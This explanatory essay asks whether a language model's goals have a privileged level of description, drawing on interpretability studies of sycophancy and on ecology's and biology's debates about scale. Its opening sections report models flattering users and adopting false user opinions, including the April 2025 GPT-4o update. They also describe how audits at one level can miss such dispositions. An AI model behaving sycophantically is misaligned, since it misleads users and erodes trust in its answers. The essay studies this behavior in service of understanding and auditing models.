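# Is There a Privileged Level of Description for a Trained Model's Goals and Behavior?

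## What it would mean for one level of description to be privileged

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Developers choose the function's general shape, and an automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers until the predictions are good. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers know the finished network exactly, including every number in it, but still do not know how it performs most of its tasks.

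One can describe a trained network in terms of the numbers in it, larger patterns in those numbers, the procedure it seems to follow, or the personality that comes across in conversation. Each of these is a level of description, a choice of which things and properties to mention. A level is privileged if it is the best one because of how the system is built, and not only because of what the observer wants to know. The opposing, pragmatic view is that the best level depends only on the question, the tools and the purpose. The dispute particularly affects statements about what a model is disposed to do and what it aims at.

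### How developers build and train a language model

The network first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of simple units called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer.

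The weights are the numbers learned in training. They determine how strongly one value influences another, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Neurons are the individual units inside the MLP blocks. A neuron's activation is its value for a given input, so activations change with every token. If a layer has 4,000 activations at one token, together they form a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in this space is a fixed proportion in which the activations change together, and it can involve every neuron slightly.

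In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token of a large and varied body of text. Post-training then turns it into a model that answers questions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe the usual post-training sequence. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns from curated pairs of instructions and good responses, and continues with preference alignment, in which it learns from human judgments about which of two responses is better. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

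### One behavior at six levels

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers use the word sycophancy for at least two kinds of behavior. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, where the model adopts the user's position, from praise, where it rates the user or the user's work too highly.

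OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders' knowledge of the internals of flattering models comes from smaller, open models that also flatter users.

A description at the level of weights covers only the trained numbers and their structure. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël traced sycophancy in ten of eleven open models to a single MLP weight matrix. Compressing the matrix along its dominant direction steadily reduced how often the model deferred to the user on forced-choice questions. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* also works at this level. It describes training a model briefly toward a behavior, training another copy toward the opposite, and subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Adding or removing the difference then strengthens or weakens the behavior.

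One can instead pick out individual neurons. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) took two small models from Google and retrained only the roughly 3 percent of MLP neurons most predictive of sycophancy.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed such a direction, *w*, for a behavior by averaging the activations over examples that show it and subtracting the average over examples that do not. To steer the model, they replaced an activation *h* with *h* + α*w*, where a positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative α weakens it. They found separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user.

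At the level of the algorithm, the description is a sequence of steps. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, science questions that it answers correctly on their own but wrongly when the user first states a wrong opinion. They copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and noted where the right answer came back. Information about the user's opinion reaches the end of the prompt at around layer 12. The model begins to retrieve an answer only at layer 17, and by then the opinion biases which answer it retrieves. A small set of early attention heads carries the opinion, and disabling them removes most of the sycophancy while barely changing the model's accuracy on questions without a stated opinion.

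A model can also be described by its character, without reference to its mechanisms, as when someone says the assistant is eager to please. *Persona vectors* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, treats sycophancy as one of several traits in a chat model's apparent personality, and calls such traits "highly fluid". The traits belong to a persona, a character that the network simulates, and users meet one called the Assistant. This level of description is closer to the others than it seems, since *Persona vectors* also links sycophancy to a direction in activation space.

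The last level is the deployed system, which includes the network, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any stored memory of the user, and the rest of the product. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question and counted how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. The rate rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference.

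### Three meanings of "level"

These six do not form a ladder, because the word "level" runs together three different relations.

Levels of description can be related as part to whole. A neuron is part of a layer, a layer is part of a network, and the network is part of ChatGPT. Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist on the last distinction, between a model and the system it is part of. In their usage, a model only returns probabilities for the next token, and only a system, which adds at least a rule for picking tokens, can do anything in the world.

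Another is grain, the size of the smallest unit that a description distinguishes. One can describe the same layer by the exact activation of each neuron, or by a single number, its position along the flattery direction. Both descriptions cover the same parts in different detail. Replacing many detailed states with fewer summary states is called coarse-graining. Ecologists face the same problem and look for domains of scale, which are ranges over which a pattern and its causes stay the same.

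The remaining meaning comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three kinds of question about any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register illustrates the distinction (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it may use decimal numerals and carry digits from right to left, or it may use binary. At the implementation level, it may use gears or a silicon chip. All three descriptions are of the whole cash register, so Marr's levels do not differ in physical scale.

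Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, hold that physical scale, degree of abstraction and Marr's levels are independent. On that reading, weights and neurons differ in scale from the deployed system, as parts of a larger whole. A feature is a more abstract summary that covers many parts, and the algorithm belongs to Marr's middle level. Character is closest to Marr's computational level, but the fit is imperfect because "eager to please" describes a manner of behaving rather than the task that level is meant to specify. Vilas and colleagues also complain that researchers tend to choose their level of abstraction arbitrarily, often because earlier studies used it. If so, a level's popularity is poor evidence that it is privileged.

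### Dispositions and goals

A disposition is what a system would do across a range of circumstances, including ones that have not occurred. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model agreed sycophantically in 93 percent of cases when the prompt had a casual tone, 5 percent when the tone was neutral, and 2 percent when the prompt had an expert framing. The model's disposition is the whole pattern rather than any one of these figures, and a good description of it would also let us correctly predict the figure for an untested tone.

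A goal is an outcome whose attribution to a system explains and predicts its choices across varied circumstances. OpenAI attributed one when it wrote that its update "aimed to please the user". This may be a figure of speech. If it is literally true, it has to predict something that a habit of praising would not. A model with the goal of winning the user's approval and a model with only a habit of praise would both be disposed to flatter in ordinary conversations. But if a user says that empty praise annoys them and that they respect harsh critics, the first model should turn critical, while the second should keep praising.

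Finding separate mechanisms inside a model does not settle whether they serve a common goal. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and false agreement use separate directions inside the model, which is evidence against a single sycophancy mechanism. But one goal can work through several mechanisms, much as a person who wants to be liked may both laugh at bad jokes and keep quiet about politics. Several unrelated habits can also add up to what looks like a goal. The finding therefore leaves open whether we could predict the model's choices by attributing a goal to it.

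### Four tests

The weights and the input together completely determine a network's output probabilities, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi show why this is not enough to make the weights the privileged level. If a network *f* gives the output *y* for an input *x*, a trace of every intermediate value in the calculation is true, complete, and a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. It is also nearly worthless as an explanation. The trace of one flattering reply would contain billions of multiplications without identifying which of them made the reply flattering, and changing one word in the question would require a new trace. *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), proposes judging explanations by accuracy and simplicity together, and the trace is perfectly accurate but extremely complex.

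So a privileged level needs marks other than truth and completeness. Four will serve for all the cases that follow.

A level has *separation* when its units interact weakly, so that one can be studied or changed with little effect on the others. The classic version is the economist Herbert Simon's near-decomposability. Vennemeyer and colleagues report something close to this for features. In Qwen3-30B, an open model, pushing along any one of their three directions strongly changed the corresponding behavior and had almost no effect on the other two. However, the separation depends on the layer. In the early layers, the directions for true and false agreement nearly coincide, with a cosine of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly converge again from layer 30.

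A level of description is *sufficient* if finer detail adds little to prediction once one knows the state at that level. Let *B* be the behavior, *C* the circumstances, *H* the description at the chosen level and *L* the finer detail beneath it. Sufficiency then means that P(*B* | *H*, *C*) ≈ P(*B* | *H*, *L*, *C*). The full set of weights meets this condition trivially, so the test is informative only for a level that discards a good deal of detail. Whether a level is sufficient also depends on which circumstances are included. "Gives way to the user" may be enough to forecast ordinary conversations, but once an engineer has disabled the heads that Chen and colleagues identified, that description predicts poorly and the forecast has to mention heads.

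*Agreement* is the condition that independent methods find the same units. Research on sycophancy has done badly on this condition so far. O'Brien and colleagues chose their neurons with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features. When they used the raw activations instead, the top-ranked weights were very different. Results also differ across studies. Noël points to one MLP matrix, O'Brien and colleagues to a few percent of neurons spread over several layers, and Chen and colleagues to early attention heads. These findings need not contradict one another, since the models differ, and a signal that heads write and an MLP later amplifies can be interrupted at either place. But they suggest that a successful intervention is weak evidence for having found the single place where a behavior resides.

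*Independence of purpose* is the condition that the same level is best for different questions. Questions about the April 2025 update seem to call for different levels. The deployed system was the right level for reducing the flattery overnight, because OpenAI's staff removed much of the harm before the full rollback by changing the system prompt on the Sunday. The heads or the features look more promising for a repair that preserves the model's accuracy. Explaining where the flattery came from requires the history of training, which is not among the six levels. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Yang and colleagues measured three open model families after each stage of training and found that most of the ordinary level of sycophancy was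 in place before preference alignment began.

### Privileged for one question or for all

A level can pass the first three tests for a single behavior. If features separate cleanly, suffice for prediction and turn up under every method for false agreement, then they are the privileged level for that behavior, and this is a fact about the network. The claim that features are also the right level for the model's arithmetic, honesty and long-term plans is much stronger, and only the fourth test bears on it. The two claims are easy to confuse because papers with evidence for the narrower one often have titles that suggest the broader one.

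Pragmatists reject the ambitious claim but can accept much of the modest one. They hold that some levels work better than others for a given question and standard of precision, and that it takes experiments to find out which, but that the question and the standard come from people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and purpose, since a rough intervention requires less detail than a safety guarantee. They quote a maxim of the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." He et al. draw a related conclusion from neuroscience, that none of Marr's levels is complete and each contributes something the others lack.

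Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi are also realists. They adapt an old argument from the philosophy of science: the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. They argue that because networks predict new data extraordinarily well, their internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the world, and there is a unique explanation inside the network for researchers to recover. They place this explanation at the algorithmic level, where its steps have to match the network's activations layer by layer. The argument gives some reason to think that there is structure to find, but much less reason to think that the structure has only one correct description, since a successful theory in physics can often be put in several ways. A level that kept proving best for people with unrelated purposes and tools would be stronger evidence against the pragmatist.

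### What an audit can miss

Whether one level is privileged matters to anyone who has to certify that a model lacks some harmful disposition. Auditors can concentrate on a single level if it is privileged for all such questions. Otherwise, finding no sign of the disposition at one level may be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

OpenAI's review before the April 2025 launch is an example. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

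Looking inside the network would not necessarily have worked better. Chen and colleagues found that largely the same early heads carry a user's opinion whether the user names an answer or just describes it, with eight of the ten most influential heads in common. When the user instead asks "Are you sure?", the overlap falls to four of ten, and some of the newly influential heads seem to work by suppressing the correct answer. An auditor who monitored only the first set and found nothing could therefore miss a model that drops its answer when a user questions it. Repairs can also help on some topics and hurt on others. After O'Brien and colleagues retrained the neurons they had selected in the smaller Gemma model, its rate of sycophantic answers fell from 91 to 50 percent on questions about language technology and from 90 to 50 percent on philosophy questions, but rose from 50 to 80 percent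 on political questions.

An audit of the network alone leaves out whatever the product adds. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, 45 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) attributes much of the sycophancy to the step that extracts memories from past chats, since models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that reread the history. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used synthetic profiles, so their results measure how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often real users encounter the problem. That sensitivity ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and a test without a profile would not have detected it.

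## Ecology and the search for natural scales

The scale of an ecological study depends on how large an area ecologists observe, how finely they divide it and how long they watch it. For a long time they made these choices largely out of habit, and many used plots of a certain size simply because earlier workers had. Wiens (1989), in *Spatial Scaling in Ecology*, cites a survey of nearly 100 field experiments, half of which used plots no more than a meter across even though the organisms differed greatly in size and kind. Vilas and colleagues make much the same complaint about levels of abstraction in research on neural networks.

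Ecology is a useful first case because ecologists have argued for decades about whether nature has its own scales, and have devised statistical tests to find them. Their argument is about size and duration. Some philosophers of biology also doubt whether the familiar hierarchy of organism, population and ecosystem is a good one, but that is a separate question.

### A larger study area can reverse the result

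Least Flycatchers and American Redstarts are small songbirds that share the hardwood forests of the northeastern United States. On plots of 4 hectares, about 200 meters on a side, flycatchers tend to keep redstarts from holding territories. Across the whole region, however, places with more flycatchers tend to have more redstarts. According to Wiens, this is probably because both species choose similar habitat. Good forest attracts many of both, and in the regional figures this outweighs the effect of local competition.

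Both results are correct. The regional correlation does not mean that flycatchers help redstarts, and removing the flycatchers from a plot might well bring more redstarts into it. But an ecologist would miss the competition with only the regional figures, and the shared habitat with only a few plots.

Sometimes the main cause of a pattern changes with scale. Phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in the sea, form patches. Up to about a kilometer, turbulence dominates their distribution. Over longer distances, the growth of the algae, grazing by tiny animals and vertical mixing of the water matter more. Beyond about 5 kilometers, currents, eddies and upwelling largely control the patches. The same causes operate in lakes, but the transitions come at shorter distances. This suggests that the transitions depend on the body of water and are not just a convention among oceanographers.

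Studying different scales can also lead whole disciplines to different conclusions. Plant physiologists, who experiment on single leaves, have concluded that leaf pores regulate how much water a plant loses. Meteorologists, who study whole stretches of vegetation, have concluded that climate is the main control. Each group can be right about the scale it studies.

### Grain and extent

An ecologist can change the scale of a study by changing its grain (the size of a single plot or sample) or its extent (the total area covered). Wiens compares these to the mesh size and overall size of a sieve. A study cannot detect patterns finer than its grain, and its results apply beyond its extent only if the same patterns continue there.

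A coarser grain usually lowers the variance, which measures how much the samples differ from one another. Suppose an ecologist counts a plant in many small square plots, called quadrats, and the counts have a variance of σ². The ecologist then merges the quadrats into groups of *N* and takes the average of each group. If the counts are unrelated to one another, high and low ones tend to cancel, and the variance of the averages is

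V(*N*) = σ² / *N*, so that log V(*N*) = log σ² − log *N*.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with a slope of −1. But plants often grow in patches, so neighboring quadrats have similar counts, and averaging them reduces the variance less. The slope then generally lies between −1 and 0, which makes it a rough measure of patchiness. For example, if σ² is 16 and each group contains four quadrats, the variance is 4 when the counts are unrelated and 16 when the counts within each group are identical.

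Enlarging the extent has the opposite effect. A wider survey takes in kinds of terrain that the smaller one missed, so the samples differ more. For practical reasons, ecologists who widen a survey usually also coarsen its grain, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart.

The effect of grain also depends on how the ecologist counts species. If a species counts only when it covers some minimum share of a quadrat, larger quadrats exclude more rare species. But if any presence counts, larger quadrats include more of them, and the same forest appears more diverse.

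A coarse description can leave out details needed for a prediction. The Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model of competition, may predict that one species will drive out another when both survive, because the model averages away the patchiness that lets them coexist. Average numbers then fail the test of sufficiency, since finer detail would change the prediction.

Coarse descriptions can also seem more sufficient than they are. Processes over large areas tend to be slow, so little changes during a short study and almost any prediction succeeds. Wiens calls such successes "pseudopredictions" and compares them to using one snapshot of a forest to predict another taken moments later.

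### Levin's case against a single natural scale

Levin (1992), in *The problem of pattern and scale in ecology*, argues that there is "no single natural scale" at which to study ecological phenomena. One reason is that ecosystems show characteristic variation on a range of scales. Another is that the mechanism behind a pattern typically operates at a different scale from the pattern. Some patterns emerge from the collective behavior of many small units, and larger-scale constraints impose others. An ecologist who has found the scale at which a pattern is clearest may therefore have to look at another scale to explain it.

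Levin also argues that observers impose a perceptual bias, a filter through which they view the system. He counts every organism as an observer of its environment, so the scale is not always the scientist's choice. A plant whose seeds can lie dormant through several bad years experiences a steadier climate than one whose seeds must sprout at once. This filter is a property of the plant, and it affects which plants survive.

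The spatial pattern of Antarctic krill, shrimp-like animals that eat phytoplankton, can differ from the patterns in water and food that seem to cause it. Levin, Morin and Powell discuss measurements that other researchers made in the ocean south of Africa in *Patterns and Processes in the Distribution and Dynamics of Antarctic Krill*, a paper for the international commission that manages Antarctic marine life. Those researchers used spectral analysis, which splits the variation along a ship's track into waves of different lengths and measures how much each length contributes. For water temperature and phytoplankton, the variation fell steeply toward shorter wavelengths, at close to the rate predicted by Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence. In that theory, variation is proportional to *k*^(−5/3), where *k* is the number of waves per kilometer, so halving the wavelength cuts the variation to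 about a third. For krill, the variation was almost the same at every wavelength.

Moving water alone may thus explain the phytoplankton patches, at least over distances of 2 to 20 kilometers, but it cannot fully explain the patches of krill, whose numbers vary far more over short distances than turbulence would allow. Levin and colleagues found a similar result in acoustic data collected near King George Island in January 1987, and inferred that most krill swarms were less than 200 meters across, the finest distance in their data. They presume that the krill's own behavior causes the extra variation.

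A simple simulation reproduced the krill figures very well. It scattered swarms about 100 meters across at random within concentrations about 20 kilometers across. Levin and colleagues still wanted a different model, because this one describes the swarms without explaining what forms them. The simulation supports the claim that no single scale is enough to describe krill. But it also suggests that krill have two natural scales, since swarms and concentrations would each have a typical size whether or not anyone measured them.

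### Domains of scale

One can therefore accept Levin's claim and still believe in several natural scales. Three years earlier, Wiens had called for "nonarbitrary, operational ways of defining and detecting scales". Ecologists at the time typically compared a few scales that seemed sensible to them, such as a single reef transect, an island and a group of islands. Wiens objected that scales that seem right to people may be irrelevant to a reef fish or a barnacle.

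Wiens proposed that nature may contain domains of scale. Each domain belongs to one phenomenon in one system, and within it the pattern either stays the same or changes steadily in one direction as the scale changes. The transitions between domains are fairly sharp, like water freezing, and one set of causes gives way to another. Ecologists can extend a finding to other scales within the same domain, but a correlation may disappear or change sign across a boundary, as it does for the flycatchers and redstarts.

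If domains exist, explanations that appeal to smaller parts will also differ depending on whether those parts lie in the same domain as the pattern, in the next one, or several domains away. According to Wiens, the main danger of such explanations is that researchers will not realize how many domain boundaries they have crossed.

Domains are only partly separate, because causes at finer and broader scales still affect what happens within them. This is close to Simon's idea of near-decomposability, with the complication that how separate a system is also depends on what one follows through it. If the birds on an island rarely leave, the island is closed as far as their population is concerned but open to the weather.

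Even with domains, the best scale still depends on purpose. Conservationists who want to save one species may concentrate on particular patches of habitat, while those who want to preserve many species may need to protect whole landscapes. The best scale also differs between organisms. A rove beetle and a vulture both scavenge, but what counts as a patch of food for one does not for the other. Wiens roughly estimates from body size that a 20-gram lizard would range over about 0.3 hectares, a 20-gram bird over about 4, and a 200-gram bird over 92.

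Of these two kinds of dependence, only the conservationists' choice reflects a human purpose. Once an ecologist has decided to study the beetle, the beetle's way of life determines what counts as a patch. Domains of scale would therefore make a scale privileged for a particular question, but not for every question.

### How a peak in variance reveals a patch size

One test Wiens recommends for finding domains comes from the plant ecologist Greig-Smith. An ecologist lays quadrats end to end, counts a species in each one, and compares neighboring quadrats. The ecologist then merges the quadrats into groups of two, compares neighboring groups, and repeats this with larger and larger groups. If neighboring groups differ unusually strongly at one size, that may be the natural size of a patch.

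Suppose 16 quadrats in a row contain 8, 10, 9, 9, 1, 2, 0, 1, 9, 8, 10, 9, 2, 0, 1 and 1 plants. The table compares the first group with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.

| Quadrats per group | Average count in each group | Mean squared difference between paired groups | Difference × group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 16 counts above | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9, 9, 1.5, 0.5, 8.5, 9.5, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
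| 4 | 9, 1, 9, 1 | 64 | 256 |
| 8 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column corrects for the effect of grain. Even when plants grow at random, the variance of group averages falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the group size. Multiplying by *N* cancels this decline, so plants scattered at random would give roughly the same figure in every row.

The invented plants instead give a peak at groups of four quadrats. With groups of one or two, both groups in a pair lie in the same thicket or the same gap, so they hardly differ. With groups of four, one group covers a whole thicket and the other a whole gap. Groups of eight each contain one thicket and one gap, so the difference averages out. If each quadrat is half a meter long, the patches are 2 meters long.

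The result depends partly on where the row begins. If the ecologist left out the first two quadrats, every group of four would be half thicket and half gap, and the peak would move to groups of two. Averaging over every possible starting point solves this problem and puts the peak back at four. A poor choice of grain or extent is harder to correct. Quadrats 10 meters long could not reveal patches of 2 meters, and a row shorter than a patch could not reveal it either.

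Ecologists can run the same test on different features of a place. If plants and soil nutrients have peaks at the same size, or seabirds and their prey do, the two may be directly linked. Another way to find domains is to measure how the detail of a pattern changes with magnification. Ecologists treat a sudden change as a sign that a different process has taken over. A natural scale that several methods found independently would do well on the test of agreement.

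Wiens notes that some phenomena may change continuously over wide ranges of scale and have no domains. Where domains do exist, their boundaries may move over time, perhaps as resources become scarcer or more plentiful. Wiens thinks the concept may help ecologists understand nature a bit better, but warns them not to treat it as an axiom.

### What later studies found

Twenty years after Levin's paper, Chave (2013), in *The Problem of Pattern and Scale in Ecology*, reviewed what ecologists had learned. Chave stresses that organisms constantly remake their own environment, so ecologists can no longer treat it as a fixed background for evolution. This is another reason to expect any boundaries between domains to move. A single best scale is also hard to reconcile with Chave's argument that how an ecosystem functions depends on changes in its mix of species and on the metabolism of cells, as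 well as on flows of energy and matter.

Rocky shores provide some of the best evidence that many patterns have no natural scale. *Spatial scales of variance in abundance of intertidal species* (2009) analyzed more than 50 species around the United Kingdom. For most of them, variance followed an inverse power law, 1/*f*^β, where *f* is spatial frequency, which is high for short distances and low for long ones. Under this law, doubling *f* multiplies the variance by 2^(−β) whatever the starting distance, so the curve has no peak and no point where its behavior changes. The study averaged over many positions along the coast, which could have hidden a weak or local peak. Even so, the result looks like the continuous change that Wiens allowed for.

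Other researchers have found signs of a natural scale. Habeeb, Trebilco and colleagues (2005), in *Determining natural scales of ecological systems*, developed ways to estimate a characteristic length scale, the scale at which the regular part of a system's dynamics is clearest. If the observation window is too small, random noise hides the regular part, and if it is too large, the regular part averages out. Earlier methods needed a long series of observations, but one of the new methods needs only three or four maps because it uses many places instead of many dates. In simulations, closely connected species gave more similar lengths than loosely connected ones, and some systems had more than one characteristic length.

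Habeeb, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Optimal Scales to Observe Habitat Dynamics*, then tried this method on a coral reef in the Turks and Caicos Islands. They used maps of the same 1.4 square kilometers from 1980, 1995 and 2001 to study dense seagrass, sparse seagrass and patches of coral. For each habitat, they calculated how accurately they could predict its dynamics from windows of different sizes. In all three cases, accuracy rose sharply with window size and then leveled off at about 300 meters, although the habitats covered very different areas and had changed by very different amounts.

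This is encouraging but limited evidence of agreement. All three figures come from the same method, and Habeeb and colleagues read them off the curves by eye. Both kinds of seagrass also had a second characteristic length of about 600 meters, but the coral did not. An area of 1.4 square kilometers has room for about fifteen separate squares 300 meters on a side but only about four that are 600 meters on a side, so the evidence for the second length comes from very little space.

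Habeeb and colleagues' interpretation would also have allowed for a mismatch. They write that very different lengths would have meant that the habitats were largely independent of one another. On that view, a mismatch would have been evidence of several systems rather than evidence against natural scales. They suggest that the habitats share a length partly because the same storms disturb them all. They also say that the characteristic length is the best scale for observing the trend of the whole system, but not necessarily for observing any one part or process in it. The best scale would therefore depend on the question even if the result were successful.

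Ecologists also face a difficulty when they use a pattern to identify its cause. Horne and Schneider (1995) point out in *Spatial Variance in Ecology* that researchers often infer the process behind a pattern by matching the scales at which variance is greatest. Zelnik, Barbier and colleagues (2024) examined this link between process and pattern in *Linking intrinsic scales of ecological processes to characteristic scales of biodiversity*, using simulations in which they set the scale of each process. Twenty species competed on a grid of 320 by 320 cells, where the environment varied over distances of about 32 cells. The researchers separately varied how far the species dispersed and how far away they competed, each from 1 to 100 cells.

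Longer dispersal distances blurred the landscape, while longer competition distances sharpened it. When both increased together, their effects partly canceled, and the landscapes looked much alike. Neither distance had much effect until it exceeded the scale of the environment. Patch size depended on how the processes combined, so an ecologist could not have inferred the scale of any one process directly from patch size.

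Detecting the scales also depended on the choice of measure. Zelnik and colleagues found that both distances clearly affected how far apart two places could be and still have similar numbers of a species. But the species-area curve, a standard graph of the number of species against the area surveyed, had no clear link to the scales they had set, apart from a bend near the scale of the environment. An ecologist who relied on that curve could have missed scales that were present.

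Most ecologists do not test for natural scales. *The spatial and temporal domains of modern ecology* (2018) surveyed 348 studies published between 2004 and 2014. Most did not clearly report their scale, and the scales at which researchers made their observations differed greatly from the scales those observations were supposed to represent.

### An equivalent test on a neural network

To look for a peak in variance inside a language model, researchers would need something like a row of quadrats. The neurons in an MLP layer don't provide one, because their order is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their weights, leaves the network computing the same function. Researchers could instead define the distance between neurons by how strongly they are connected or how similarly they respond, but then the peak might depend on the definition. Ecologists largely avoid this problem because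 the distance between two plots does not depend on what grows in them.

Layers, however, have a natural order. To study sycophancy, researchers could disable the attention heads in one layer at a time and record how much the rate of false agreement changes. They could then do the same for blocks of two, four and eight neighboring layers, and look for a block size at which the effects of neighboring blocks differ unusually strongly. They would have to disable each whole block rather than average the single-layer results, because one layer may compensate for the loss of another. For features, the grain could be the number of entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

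The extent would include the range of prompts. The model whose sycophancy depended heavily on the prompt's tone shows how much a narrow set of prompts can hide. Researchers would need to vary the grain and the prompts separately, because if they changed both at once, they couldn't tell which had moved the peak.

A peak for false agreement under one method would be weak evidence of a natural scale. The evidence would be stronger if the peak stayed at the same block size with new prompts and a different way of intervening, and stronger still if that block size also mattered for arithmetic or honesty. If the differences instead followed a power law, as they do for most of the shore species, the choice of block size would be up to the researcher.

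Vennemeyer and colleagues found that true and false agreement separate only in the later layers, which hints at boundaries between layers. But they compared layers one at a time, so they varied the position in the network and not the grain. No published experiment appears to have varied grain and extent separately in a language model and looked for a peak of this kind in its dispositions.

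## Biology's ladder of levels and the case that levels are chosen

Biology textbooks usually arrange life as a ladder. Molecules make up cells, cells make up organisms, organisms of one species make up a population, and populations make up an ecosystem. The rungs of this ladder depend on what is made of what, whereas the scales that ecologists look for are ranges of size and duration. If the ladder were sound, it would be a good example of privileged levels, because every biologist could use the same rungs whatever the question.

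In *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, Potochnik and McGill (2012) argue that the ladder of levels is not sound. Potochnik, a philosopher, and McGill, an ecologist, find the same ladder in both fields. Nearly all ecology textbooks follow it. Philosophers know it best from a 1958 paper by Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam, who listed six levels from elementary particles to social groups and matched each with a branch of science. Oppenheim and Putnam hoped that scientists would eventually explain the findings of each branch in terms of the branch below.

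### What the ladder should imply

Potochnik and McGill grant that every whole has smaller parts and that a whole's properties cannot change unless something changes among smaller things. They object to the further claims that people attach to these two facts.

Composition in biology doesn't fit a strict ladder, which would require everything on a rung to consist of things from the rung directly below, and things on the same rung to have the same kinds of parts. An ecosystem contains loose molecules of waste as well as populations, and a tissue contains the large molecules that hold its cells together as well as the cells themselves. Humans and single-celled organisms are both on the organism rung, but a human body has organs, while a single-celled organism has neither organs nor cells as parts.

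Properties do not fit neatly into levels either. Some fish escape predators by looking like a fallen leaf on a stream bed. This camouflage depends on the fish's pigment cells, its overall shape and its habit of lying on its side. It also depends on leaves in the stream and on predators that hunt by sight in daylight. No single level contains all of these, and several are not parts of the fish.

One organism can affect another through a scent molecule, through a sperm or egg cell, or by eating it. Influence can also skip rungs of the ladder in either direction. Waste molecules affect whole ecosystems, and migration from a wide region affects which species live in a small plot. People who rely on the ladder tend to assume instead that things affect others on their own rung, through processes on the rung below. Higher rungs are also not always more complex or slower to change, though the same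 people infer that they are. Fairly simple equations describe the cycles of predators and their prey, even though the individual animals interact in complicated ways. A large population can die out suddenly, while a new complex of genes may take thousands of generations to evolve.

The last claim is about laws and explanations. Many scientists who have given up on deriving biology from physics still trust the theory about smaller things when two theories conflict. After McGill gave a talk on large-scale ecology, a prominent ecologist objected that "if it is not based in population processes, it is not science". Potochnik and McGill see no general reason for this preference. Models of physiology usually leave out competition between species, which helps produce the patterns that large-scale ecologists study. Models in population genetics often estimate natural selection from one measurement,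 such as the number of young raised to weaning, and omit ecological information that models of whole organisms include. The best theory of the parts can be a poor theory of the whole, even if the parts fully determine the whole.

The counterexamples about composition are stronger than those about causes. The claim about composition has to hold everywhere to produce a universal ladder, so a few exceptions are enough to refute it. The examples about causes refute a strict rule but don't rule out a tendency. Potochnik and McGill themselves report that organisms tend to compete with others of similar size, eat organisms about a tenth as large, and catch infections from organisms hundreds of times smaller.

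### Scale instead of rungs

Potochnik and McGill would replace the ladder with scale, which is continuous and does not depend on what is part of what. Biologists can still divide a scale into "quasi levels" where one set of causes gives way to another. McGill suggests, for example, that chance decides whether a bird species occupies a spot a few meters wide. Interactions with other species matter more over somewhat larger areas, habitat over tens to hundreds of kilometers, and climate over a continent. These quasi levels closely resemble Wiens's domains of scale.

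Their main example is a squirrel and an oak. Both are individual organisms, so they are at the same level, but the squirrel is about 0.1 meters tall and the tree about 10. Oaks produce most of their acorns in occasional bursts, a pattern called masting, which probably evolved in response to the animals that eat the acorns. One squirrel cannot eat enough to affect the tree's evolution, so a biologist who studies masting has to compare one tree with a whole population of squirrels. But the difference in size hardly matters to a biologist who studies how fast oaks spread north as the climate warms, because squirrels carry the acorns and the two species disperse over similar distances.

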